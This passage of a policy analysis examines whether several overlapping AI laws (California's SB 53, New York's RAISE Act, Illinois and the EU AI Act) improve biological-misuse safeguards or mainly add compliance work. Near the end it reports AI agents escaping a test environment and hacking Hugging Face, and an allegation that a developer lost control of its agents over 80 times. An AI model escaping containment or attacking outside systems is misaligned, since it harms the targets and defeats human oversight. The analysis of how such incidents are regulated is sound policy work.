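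Suppose a developer quietly drops a biological test that it promised in its safety framework. Suppose also that each regulator has a 30% chance of missing this, because it is idle, lacks expertise or serves the industry it oversees. If the regulators fail independently, the chance that all three state regulators miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Adding the EU's AI Office, with the same chance of failure, would lower that to 0.8%.

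The result depends on regulators making errors independently. Regulators that rely on the same misleading system card may fail together. If there is a 10% chance of such a common failure, and each regulator still misses the dropped test 30% of the time overall, three regulators will all miss it about 11% of the time. Adding more regulators cannot bring that figure below 10%.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argue against the idea that public bodies should always remove duplication. They describe how Chrysler stopped keeping spare parts to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants where nobody was on strike. They recommend adding spares only where a single failure would be devastating, as Boeing did when it gave the 747 three inertial navigation systems. A failed safeguard against biological weapons could be devastating, but supporters of having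 several regimes still have to explain why the regulator is what most needs duplicating, since the same money could pay for a second filter or another team of outside testers.

The strongest reason is legal. If California's attorney general does nothing about the dropped test, New York's can still sue, and one successful case may be enough to make the developer restore it. This fits Hirshleifer's description of a "best-shot" good, where everyone gets as much protection as the most active regulator provides. The arbitrage argument, in which the weakest supplier sets the level of protection, can also hold, because none of these regulators can act against a supplier outside every regime. A known weakness of best-shot goods is that each contributor is tempted to leave the work to others.

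### Who makes these arguments

State officials are the most visible defenders of state AI laws. Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys general and 280 state lawmakers wrote to Congress in 2025 to oppose putting preemption in the annual defence bill. Governor Newsom, the National Conference of State Legislatures, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, also opposed it. Support is bipartisan. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed AI safety rules and insists that the state has a right to make them. Earlier in 2025, after pressure from governors and attorneys general, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

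These officials are defending their own powers, so they have an interest in the outcome, as the companies do. Most of them also argue about who may legislate, or about protecting residents while Congress does nothing. Nicole Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, quoted by GovTech, considers state regulation less than ideal but necessary until a comprehensive federal scheme exists. Her argument supports having some rules instead of none, and someone who accepts it could still prefer one good federal law to four regimes.

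Groups that campaign for stronger safeguards can likewise support a particular law without defending fragmentation in general. The NYU Stern Center's support for the Illinois law, for example, doesn't mean it believes several regimes protect people better than one. Weinberg comes closer to that view but also wants Congress to set a federal floor for existential safety and national security, with states free to go further. That floor would presumably cover biological weapons.

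Frazier, a critic of state laws, accepts much of the market argument. According to Governing, Frazier says that state rules on training and evaluating models in effect set the standard for the whole country, because companies cannot afford to tailor their products to each state. Frazier takes this as evidence that a state is doing Congress's job, while supporters of the California effect see it as the reason one state's law can protect everybody.

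### What each argument needs

The market argument works only if the strictest rule requires real protection. If the rule only requires a developer to publish its own standards, as most of the state duties do, the developer can comply everywhere without changing its biological filters. Applying the stricter safeguards everywhere must also cost less than maintaining different versions for different places, and must drive away few customers. Even then, supporters need a reason to prefer several regimes, because one equally strict federal law would give Americans the same protection. Their best reason is that Congress might agree only on a weaker rule than the strictest state or the EU would adopt.

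When legislatures copy one another's laws, safeguards get stronger only if the later laws improve biological protection and not just paperwork. Legislators must also be able to resist companies that want to make an early, weak law the national standard.

Learning from different rules requires measurable results. Biological attacks are too rare for counting them to show which law works, so researchers would have to test the safeguards directly and repeatedly. Regulators would have to share their findings, and legislators would have to be willing to repeal rules that fail.

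The insurance argument holds only if regulators can spot a weak biological safeguard without relying entirely on the developer's account. They must also have separate staff and answer to different political leaders, so that one election or lobbying campaign does not disable them all. At least one must be willing to bring a case that the others have declined.

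## Whether compliance takes time from safety work

The argument that compliance diverts time from safety work depends on how many hours it takes, but people on both sides have mostly not counted them. Neither Omaar nor Kirkwood, writing in CyberScoop, gives a figure in hours or dollars for any developer. Weinberg dismisses the costs as trivial for frontier developers, also without giving a figure, but says he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation.

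In principle, a developer could measure the effect simply by recording who worked on each filing, under which law, and what testing or engineering they postponed to do it. Without such records, the evidence comes from governments' estimates of their own costs and from other industries.

### What official estimates count

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis from August, estimates the bill's cost to the state but not to developers. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year on eight staff and outside consultants. The analysis covers a stricter version of the bill than the one Newsom signed, with yearly audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. By September, legislators had dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, according to the California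 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

A new commission would cost the state far more. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on fiscal matters, estimated that a proposed ballot measure creating a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The office said companies might change their research or investment in response, but that this was uncertain.

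New York and Illinois both divide their regulator's expenses among the large frontier developers. If New York's office costs the same $2 million a year that California expected to spend, and five companies share the bill equally, each would pay $400,000, or 0.08% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". Weinberg is probably right about the money. But a company that can easily afford its share could still employ only eight people who understand both virology and language models.

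If a government did estimate developers' hours, the number would need careful reading. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which estimated that each report takes 1.98 hours. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) put the figure at 21.41 hours, almost eleven times as much. The Institute represents banks and published the survey as part of a submission disputing the official number, so it had a reason to favor a high estimate.

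Part of the gap may also come from what each side counted, since much of the work on a suspicious payment happens before anyone fills in the form. Biological safeguards raise the same problem. Summarising a set of tests for a state regulator might take an afternoon, while the tests themselves take months. Counting those months as compliance time gives a very large total, even though most of it is the safety work that the critics want to protect.

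### Security chiefs in banks and critical infrastructure

Cybersecurity is the nearest field in which people have quantified the complaint that compliance takes time from safety work. In August 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, invited comments on overlapping rules. It received 86 responses from 11 of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and from trade associations, nonprofits and research organisations. The respondents, many of them membership bodies, together represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organisations.

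The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) includes a comment from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, that many security chiefs in finance report spending from 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. Many respondents also said that complying with several regimes aimed at the same risk had left them with less to spend on security programmes. The American Chemistry Council complained of moving resources from essential risk management to "potentially less effective compliance-driven activities". These complaints, from people with years of experience of overlapping rules, closely match the argument that compliance diverts resources from safety work.

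This evidence is weak as a measurement because the office ran an open call for comments, which attracts people with complaints, and "many" security chiefs are not a representative sample. The respondents also had an interest in the outcome. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), for example, wrote to senators supporting a bill to harmonise cybersecurity rules, arguing that security staff need enough time for critical work. The R Street Institute (2024), a think tank that analysed the responses, found that many suggestions did not fit the government's stated goal, perhaps because respondents had not fully understood what the government meant by harmonisation.

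OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization Need to Be Done Correctly Not Quickly* gives a second range, 30–40% for security chiefs in finance, and attributes it to a senior official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The official may have been repeating what banks had told the GAO, in which case both ranges have the same source and the second does not independently confirm the first.

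The Office of the National Cyber Director said that its summaries of the comments did not represent its own views, but it clearly took the complaint seriously. Its *We Need to Harmonize Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) called it "overwhelmingly evident" that respondents saw a threat to security as well as to business. Leiserson (2024), testifying for the office before a Senate committee, said the stakes were too high to keep the existing arrangements. Change was still slow, and the GAO noted that the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy and its implementation plan called for a harmonisation initiative but set no time frame for the later steps.

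Banks also face much more regulation than frontier developers do. In testimony to a House committee, Warren (2024) described resident examiners who check whether a bank has proper security controls. Banks must also follow rules on incident reporting, breach notification and data privacy from several other agencies. The National Cyber Director's office wrote of knitting together "dozens of regulatory regimes". A frontier developer faces four such regimes on biological misuse, and none of the three state laws puts an examiner in its offices.

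The job titles don't match well either. A chief security officer is an executive who answers to regulators as a normal part of the job. The closest equivalent at an AI company is probably the head of safety policy, and we can't infer much from that person's schedule about how a virologist on the testing team spends the week.

The 30–50% figure covers all compliance time, including what a single regulator would require, so even if it were perfectly measured, it would not show how much time is lost to fragmentation. Some respondents drew this distinction. The Aerospace Industries Association called binding minimum security rules "appropriate and necessary" and asked only for simpler rules and fewer repeated audits. The cybersecurity evidence makes it plausible that overlapping regimes take time from specialists, but it can't show how much time a biology team loses to AI laws beyond the first.

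### Shared work and repeated work

Some of a developer's compliance work is shared across regimes and would be required even under a single law. This work takes F hours and consists of assessing whether a model could help with a biological weapon, writing the safety framework and summarising the results. Each regime then adds d hours for tasks such as learning its definitions, using its portal and answering its officials. With n regimes, compliance takes F + nd hours. Harmonising the rules lowers n without changing F.

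Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance takes 4,000 hours a year regardless of the number of regimes (F), plus 500 hours for each regime (d). Four regimes then require 4,000 + 4 × 500 = 6,000 hours. If a developer has 60 safety staff who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 108,000 hours in total, compliance takes 5.6% of their time. One regime would require 4,500 hours, or 4.2%.

The average understates the burden on the people who matter most for biology. Suppose eight biology specialists, who have 14,400 working hours between them, do a quarter of the compliance work. They would spend 1,500 hours on it (10.4% of their time) under four regimes and 1,125 hours (7.8%) under one. As the critics suspect, the specialists spend a larger share of their time on compliance than their colleagues do, but three quarters of that work would remain if every government in the example adopted a single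 law.

American preemption could not go that far, because a federal law that replaced the three state laws would leave the EU's rules in place. Such a law would reduce n from four to two and give the eight specialists back 250 hours a year in total, less than one working week each. The table shows how the result changes with d. Each cell gives the share of time for all safety staff, then for the biology specialists.

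| Extra work per regime (d) | Four regimes | Two regimes (one federal law and the EU) | One regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 4.1%; 7.6% | 3.9%; 7.3% | 3.8%; 7.1% |
| 500 hours | 5.6%; 10.4% | 4.6%; 8.7% | 4.2%; 7.8% |
| 2,000 hours | 11.1%; 20.8% | 7.4%; 13.9% | 5.6%; 10.4% |

If d is 100 hours, fragmentation hardly matters. If d is 2,000 hours, four regimes take a fifth of the biologists' year, and a single federal law would substantially reduce that burden. Omaar's argument depends on a value near the bottom row and Weinberg's on one near the top, but neither author gives a reason to prefer one value.

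The example probably overstates the biologists' share of the repeated work. A lawyer can file the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require without a biologist's help. If the biologists do a quarter of the shared work but only a tenth of the repeated work, they spend 8.3% of their time on compliance under four regimes and 7.3% under one. The difference then falls from 2.6 percentage points to one.

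The laws also did not create all of the shared work, F. In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary industry practice. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, likewise described the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Repealing every statute would therefore save a developer with such commitments fewer than 4,000 hours of shared work, unless it also broke them.

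The argument that compliance takes time from safety work looked most persuasive during a crisis, which yearly averages can miss. But the statutes require less work at that point than their deadlines suggest. The incident reports for California, New York and Illinois all center on the same few facts: the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. All three states let a developer file an amended report later. A biologist might need to help with the second and third items, but one paragraph could serve all three states. Repeated phone calls from officials who want to know more are a greater threat to the biologists' time in those first days, and the statutes don't limit those calls.

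### How much repetition the statutes already remove

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized", and a comparison of the texts supports this for published documents. Each law requires a safety framework to cover the same ten topics in the same order, from the use of national and international standards to the risks of internal use. The transparency report has the same seven basic items in each state, and a large frontier developer must add the same four summaries about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, so documents written for New York also satisfy the other two states.

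To align the RAISE Act with California's law, New York's legislators replaced their own definition of a large developer and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Because one system card can serve all three states, a developer's biologists need to write up a risk assessment only once. Wilson Sonsini lists machine-readable summaries among Illinois's additions, but those are a job for a software engineer.

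By default, a developer privately files a summary of internal-use risk every quarter in each of the three states, for a total of twelve a year. But each law allows another reasonable schedule, though in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to it. A developer could ask to send the same summary to all three states on the same day.

California and Illinois have also prevented a patchwork of local rules. The California Legislature's *SB 53* overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. Without these clauses, the number of separate sets of rules could have grown much faster.

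The three state laws are well on the way to harmonisation but have almost no reciprocity, a distinction drawn by the National Cyber Director's office. Under harmonisation, regulators use a common set of requirements. Under reciprocity, one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has met them. For instance, if a banking regulator has checked that a bank's staff log in with a second proof of identity, another regulator would accept that finding and not check again.

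Their clauses on federal law show how narrow the exceptions are:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules the state can accept | Federal only | Federal only | Federal only |
| Must the regulator designate a qualifying rule? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, reduction of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
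| What the developer can satisfy this way | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The corresponding duties under the Act |

Illinois offers the most relief from duplicate requirements, but on the strictest conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a clause that lets a developer meet the state's requirements by following a federal regime if that regime is at least substantially equivalent on all three points, so a federal law without audits would not qualify.

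A successful designation would save a developer some drafting, but the state would still regulate it. A developer that relies on a federal incident rule in New York must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it files the original with the federal government. In New York and Illinois, breaking the designated federal rule also breaks the state law, so a state attorney general could still sue a developer that a federal agency had cleared.

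None of these clauses covers the EU Code, though legislators have considered recognizing it. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as compliant with one of the bill's central duties if the developer had a substantially similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the Code's safety and security requirements. An agreement with a federal agency could have the same effect. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI sought similar recognition from California. Recognizing the Code would help biology specialists more than further alignment between the states, because the Code requires the most detailed account of their tests.

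Regulators could also share the confidential safety reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states do this through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act allows the state's new office to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Sharing would not by itself remove a developer's duty to file in California or Illinois, but it could spare the developer's scientists from explaining the same test to three sets of officials. Those conversations may well be the largest part of d.

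Most large companies already seem to work from a single set of compliance documents. Bryan McGowan, who leads AI governance at the consultancy KPMG, said in S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) that most of them build one framework on international standards rather than tailoring compliance to each state. KPMG has hardly changed its own framework since 2023, despite thousands of proposed rule changes. KPMG sells this kind of advice, and McGowan was describing companies that use AI as well as those that build it, but frontier developers have an easier task because the state laws that cover them were largely copied from one another.

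### Compliance that is also safety work

Some compliance work is also safety work, so the calculations so far, which count every compliance hour as lost to safety, overstate the loss. A company can't write an honest summary of a biological test unless someone has run the test, kept the results and considered whether they justify releasing the model. The state laws require a large frontier developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model and how it uses outsiders to check whether the safeguards work, so a developer that had never considered these questions would have to start.

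The laws may also help safety staff in arguments inside the company, which might justify a few hundred hours of paperwork. Before SB 53, a biologist who wanted to delay a launch to finish a promised test could appeal to company policy, but a product manager under pressure might waive it. Now the company risks a penalty if it breaks its own safety framework. Illinois also requires auditors to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the requirements. Staff responsible for catastrophic risk must also have an anonymous way to raise concerns, and the company must normally pass those concerns to its officers and directors at least every quarter.

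There are good reasons to doubt that this always happens. McGowan said it is fairly easy to design a governance programme and much harder to find out whether the systems work. KPMG's own tests had found guardrails "not functioning as intended" in outside suppliers' AI systems. In comments to the National Cyber Director, Verizon supported a widely used federal security framework but warned that some companies' use of it is "nascent and minimalistic". Similarly, a biology team can spend a month writing a good description of its filters without learning whether they stop anyone.

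The reply is also much stronger for the first filing (F) than for each additional one (d). A scientist may find a flaw in a test while explaining it to one regulator, but filing the same summary in a third portal exposes nothing. The benefits of the first filing are a reason to have regulation, not to have fragmented regulation, because one good law would provide them too.

Some of d is new work, however, which complicates the case for harmonising. In the formula, the Illinois audit looks like a burden created by fragmentation, but it is also the only state requirement that has an independent outsider check whether a developer kept its promises. A federal law modelled on California's would save developers the audit hours by abolishing the audit, while one modelled on Illinois's would keep the audit and remove only the duplicate filings. Both would count as harmonisation, but they would have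 very different effects on biological safeguards.

A second audit would be harder to defend. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require each large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether it had followed its safety framework. From 2029 the verifier would need New York's accreditation, and the bill has no clause accepting an audit done for another state. A developer could try to hire one firm for both audits, but if that firm lacked New York's accreditation, the same biologists might have to take two sets of auditors through the same tests each year. This duplication could move a developer towards the bottom row of the table. Legislators could prevent it by adding a sentence that accepts an equivalent Illinois audit.

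## Whether the strictest rule sets a model's safeguards everywhere

The time developers spend on four regimes would be easier to justify if the strictest regime improved biological safeguards for everyone. For that to happen, a law has to change what a developer does, and the developer has to apply that change where no law requires it.

The dates the laws took effect give a rough check on whether they changed safeguards. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws do not start until January 2027, so any effect they have had so far must come from developers preparing for them.

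| Company | Main early step on biological risk | Date | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Framework restricting release of models with high chemical or biological risk | February 2025 | No duty in force |
| Anthropic | Filters and tighter weight security for Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | No duty in force |
| OpenAI | Biology monitor for o3 and o4-mini, then fuller safeguards for ChatGPT agent | April and 17 July 2025 | No duty in force |
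| Google DeepMind | Extra precautions for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | AI Act duties began the next day |
| xAI | Grok 4 model card describing biological and chemical filters | 20 August 2025 | AI Act duties in force, but not yet enforceable |

### Safeguards that came before the laws

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 promised stricter safeguards for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get them. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the stricter safeguards. Both models faced the same laws, so the law cannot explain the difference in safeguards.

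OpenAI followed the same pattern. It had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and ChatGPT agent was the first model it treated as having "High" biological capability, again as a precaution. Google DeepMind acted when Deep Think reached an early-warning level in the company's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. For Anthropic and OpenAI, and probably for Google, the best explanation is that a more capable model triggered a rule the company had already written for itself.

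Meta published its safety framework in February 2025 to meet a voluntary commitment. Companies that signed the commitments at Seoul in 2024 had promised to publish such frameworks by the Paris summit that month. Governments had pressed for that promise, but no statute required it.

Developers may also have been preparing for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. This could partly explain the timing of their policies, particularly Google's. It explains less about Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which are older than the Act's final text.

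Similarities between the laws and company practice are weak evidence that the laws caused the practice, because legislators borrowed from companies. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Anthropic wrote its transparency proposal as a recommendation to legislators.

Customers seem to have pushed mostly for looser biological safeguards. Biological filters interfere with some legitimate research, and OpenAI introduced an access programme with GPT-5 in August 2025 to give vetted life-science customers a less restricted version. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier with a good safety record, but that would hardly explain why Anthropic applied the filters to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4.

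Legal coverage did not match the strength of safeguards very well either. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It did not name Anthropic, which had been running its new biological filters for five months.

### What OpenAI wrote for the new laws

The new laws have produced new documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). It serves as both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code.

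OpenAI combined the two sets of rules in one document. It covers all four risks on the Code's list, including harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Its figures for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, match California's. This roughly fits the market argument, since a company that answers to two governments saves work by writing one document that satisfies both. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes, so California's attorney general may be able to enforce some promises that OpenAI made mainly for EU regulators.

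The biological thresholds are older than either set of duties. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

- In Tier 1, a model offers little advantage over public information or search engines, or gives minor help to experts.
- In Tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- In Tier 3, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

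Tiers 2 and 3 repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds that OpenAI adopted in April 2025. The laws may have changed how carefully OpenAI runs its tests or records its decisions, but after both sets of duties took effect, a model still had to be just as capable as before to count as a serious biological risk.

OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as its own approach, including where its practices go beyond the law. In December 2025, Anthropic similarly published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. A company with two documents can leave its most ambitious promises out of the one it must legally follow. This partly supports critics who expect regulation to produce cautious paperwork, though neither company gave up its voluntary policy. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements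 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so lying about the voluntary policy could still be illegal.

### xAI

If the strictest rule set safeguards everywhere, companies under the same rules should have fairly similar safeguards. xAI fits that prediction least well.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report, an omission that researchers at rival companies criticised. At the end of that month, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signatories get legal certainty that other companies do not. On 20 August xAI published a risk management framework and the Grok 4 model card.

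This step fits a legal explanation better than any other in the table, since it came three weeks after xAI announced that it would sign and 18 days after the AI Act's duties began. But xAI had promised a framework at Seoul and had already missed its own deadline for it. The criticism in July might have led xAI to produce a model card even without any law.

Under the August framework's limit for malicious use, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A promise this precise is easy to enforce, but it can still be weak. If a model answered 1 in 20 and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer rarely gives a person everything they need, but a determined attacker can try many more than 20 times.

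SB 53 does not seem to have brought xAI's public documents up to its competitors' level. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes that xAI complies with the law through a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to require the transparency that competitors typically provide. His criticism is about disclosure, and how well a company describes its filters may not match how well they work.

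The EU has more leverage, because a signatory must give the AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each model. xAI does not have to publish these in full, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it strengthened its filters for Europe or whether any improvement reached users elsewhere. xAI and OpenAI are subject to the same two regimes but publish very different amounts of information. On disclosure, at least, the rules have set a common minimum and let companies decide how far to exceed it.

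### When a published promise becomes enforceable

A disclosure law can still affect safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations. Before 2026, a company that broke such a promise risked bad publicity and perhaps a consumer protection case. Since then, it has also risked a civil penalty under SB 53.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists and whistleblowers exposing violations, or on the attorney general suspecting them. Private groups can publish accusations but cannot sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law's penalties (McGuireWoods, 2025).

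One such group, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI several times of breaking the law. Its first public accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that it could. It admitted that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

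The September accusation concerns biology more directly. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers from its new framework, including the biological ones. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

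For biology, the omission is probably less serious than it sounds, because the two frameworks use nearly the same biological thresholds and a reader can translate a "High" rating into Tier 2. The Midas Project has a stronger complaint about loss of control, for which it says the Preparedness Framework has no matching assessment. Even so, OpenAI may have a defence, because the new framework's passage on risk analysis says the company uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A court would have to decide how far OpenAI can rely on that phrase.

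These disputes show that a company's published promises can bind it, but that vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. Without the published frameworks, the Midas Project would have had no standard to hold OpenAI to.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

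California's SB 53 also played little visible part in the state's response to the largest AI incident of the year. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Biological near misses could also fall below that threshold.

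California Attorney General Rob Bonta said on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company gave investigators little beyond public or redacted material.

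The case concerns hacking, but the legal theory could also apply to a broken promise about biological filters. Under that theory, a published safety claim may be enforceable even without a frontier AI law, so SB 53 may add less than it first appears to. If a court ordered OpenAI to secure its model-testing environment, the company could hardly limit the improvement to Californians.

Advocacy groups filed a broader case the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It also relies on California's unfair competition law and cites the hacking incidents. By early December, no court had ruled on the companies' safeguards in either suit.

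The EU has gone further in using powers written for AI models, though it has only just begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes new channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on others' models. It also quotes a member of the European Parliament complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

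On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the EU could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine or recall under these powers had become public by early December. The threat is more serious than California's, because losing access to the European market would cost a company far more than $1 million. But it came more than a year after most of the safeguards in the table, so it cannot have been the main reason for them.

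### Which biological safeguards could differ by country

Even if a law strengthens a safeguard, the developer may not use the stronger version in other countries. According to the market argument, a developer will apply the strict rule everywhere if doing so costs less than keeping separate versions or leaving the strict market. The cost of keeping a second version varies a good deal among biological safeguards.

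| Safeguard | What a second version would require | Likely reach of one strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology from training data | A second training run | Everywhere |
| Training the model to refuse | More training and another round of tests | Usually everywhere |
| Security around the weights | Weaker protection for some copies, which would put the whole model at risk | Everywhere |
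| Filters on prompts and answers | Different settings on the developer's servers | Could stop at the border |
| Account checks | Different sign-up rules | Could stop at the border |
| Monitoring after release | Different rules for reviewing users' activity | Could stop at the border |

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI switched on in 2025 relied heavily on filters and monitoring, which are among the easiest safeguards to vary. OpenAI's special access programme shows that a developer can already run its filters at more than one setting. A company that can loosen its filters for a vaccine laboratory could technically do the same for a whole country.

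A company has good reasons not to loosen its safeguards in countries with weaker rules, even apart from attackers who disguise their location. Narrow biological filters affect few ordinary customers, so the company gains little by turning them off in one country, and a biological attack involving its model would ruin its reputation wherever the attacker lived. Companies are therefore likely to apply a strict rule on narrow filters everywhere, even though a second version of the model would be cheap. They might not do the same with a rule that blocked most questions about virology.

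A strict rule on account checks may not affect other users if a company can easily identify the people it covers. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. Bullock says that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The rule affected everyone presumably because a public service can't easily check each person's citizenship. Country of residence is easier to check, so a strict European rule on accounts would be less likely to affect users elsewhere.

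Developers can also keep a product out of a market with strict rules. Meta's licence terms for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. The restriction shows that a large company will sometimes leave part of a rich market instead of offering one version everywhere, although biological risk was not the stated reason.

### Separating the law from other causes

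The record up to December 2026 supports a limited version of the market argument. Laws have changed what developers publish, and OpenAI now uses one framework for two regimes. There is much less evidence that laws have strengthened biological safeguards, and the best candidate is xAI in August 2025. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably push companies towards safer practices. That may still happen, since the EU has been able to enforce the Act for only four months.

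SB 53 may also be doing what its designers wanted without changing any filters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes its aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

Outside testers could check whether a new legal duty changes safeguards by attacking several developers' filters with the same methods before and after it takes effect. They would also need to test a comparison group of developers with similarly capable models that the duty does not cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that covered developers' filters block 80% of attacks before the law and 92% afterwards, while the other group's rate rises from 70% to 80%. Attributing the covered developers' full 12-point improvement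 to the law would overstate its effect, because the other group improved by 10 points without being covered. The estimated effect is the difference, 2 percentage points.

A comparison group of companies outside the laws would be hard to assemble, because the laws tend to cover the companies with very capable models. Smaller developers may also copy the filters of larger ones, which would hide part of the laws' effect. Testers could partly avoid these problems by comparing a developer's biological filters with its protections against a harm that the frontier laws do not target, such as small-scale fraud. If only the biological filters improved after a new legal duty began, the law would be a more plausible cause than a general improvement in the company's safety work.

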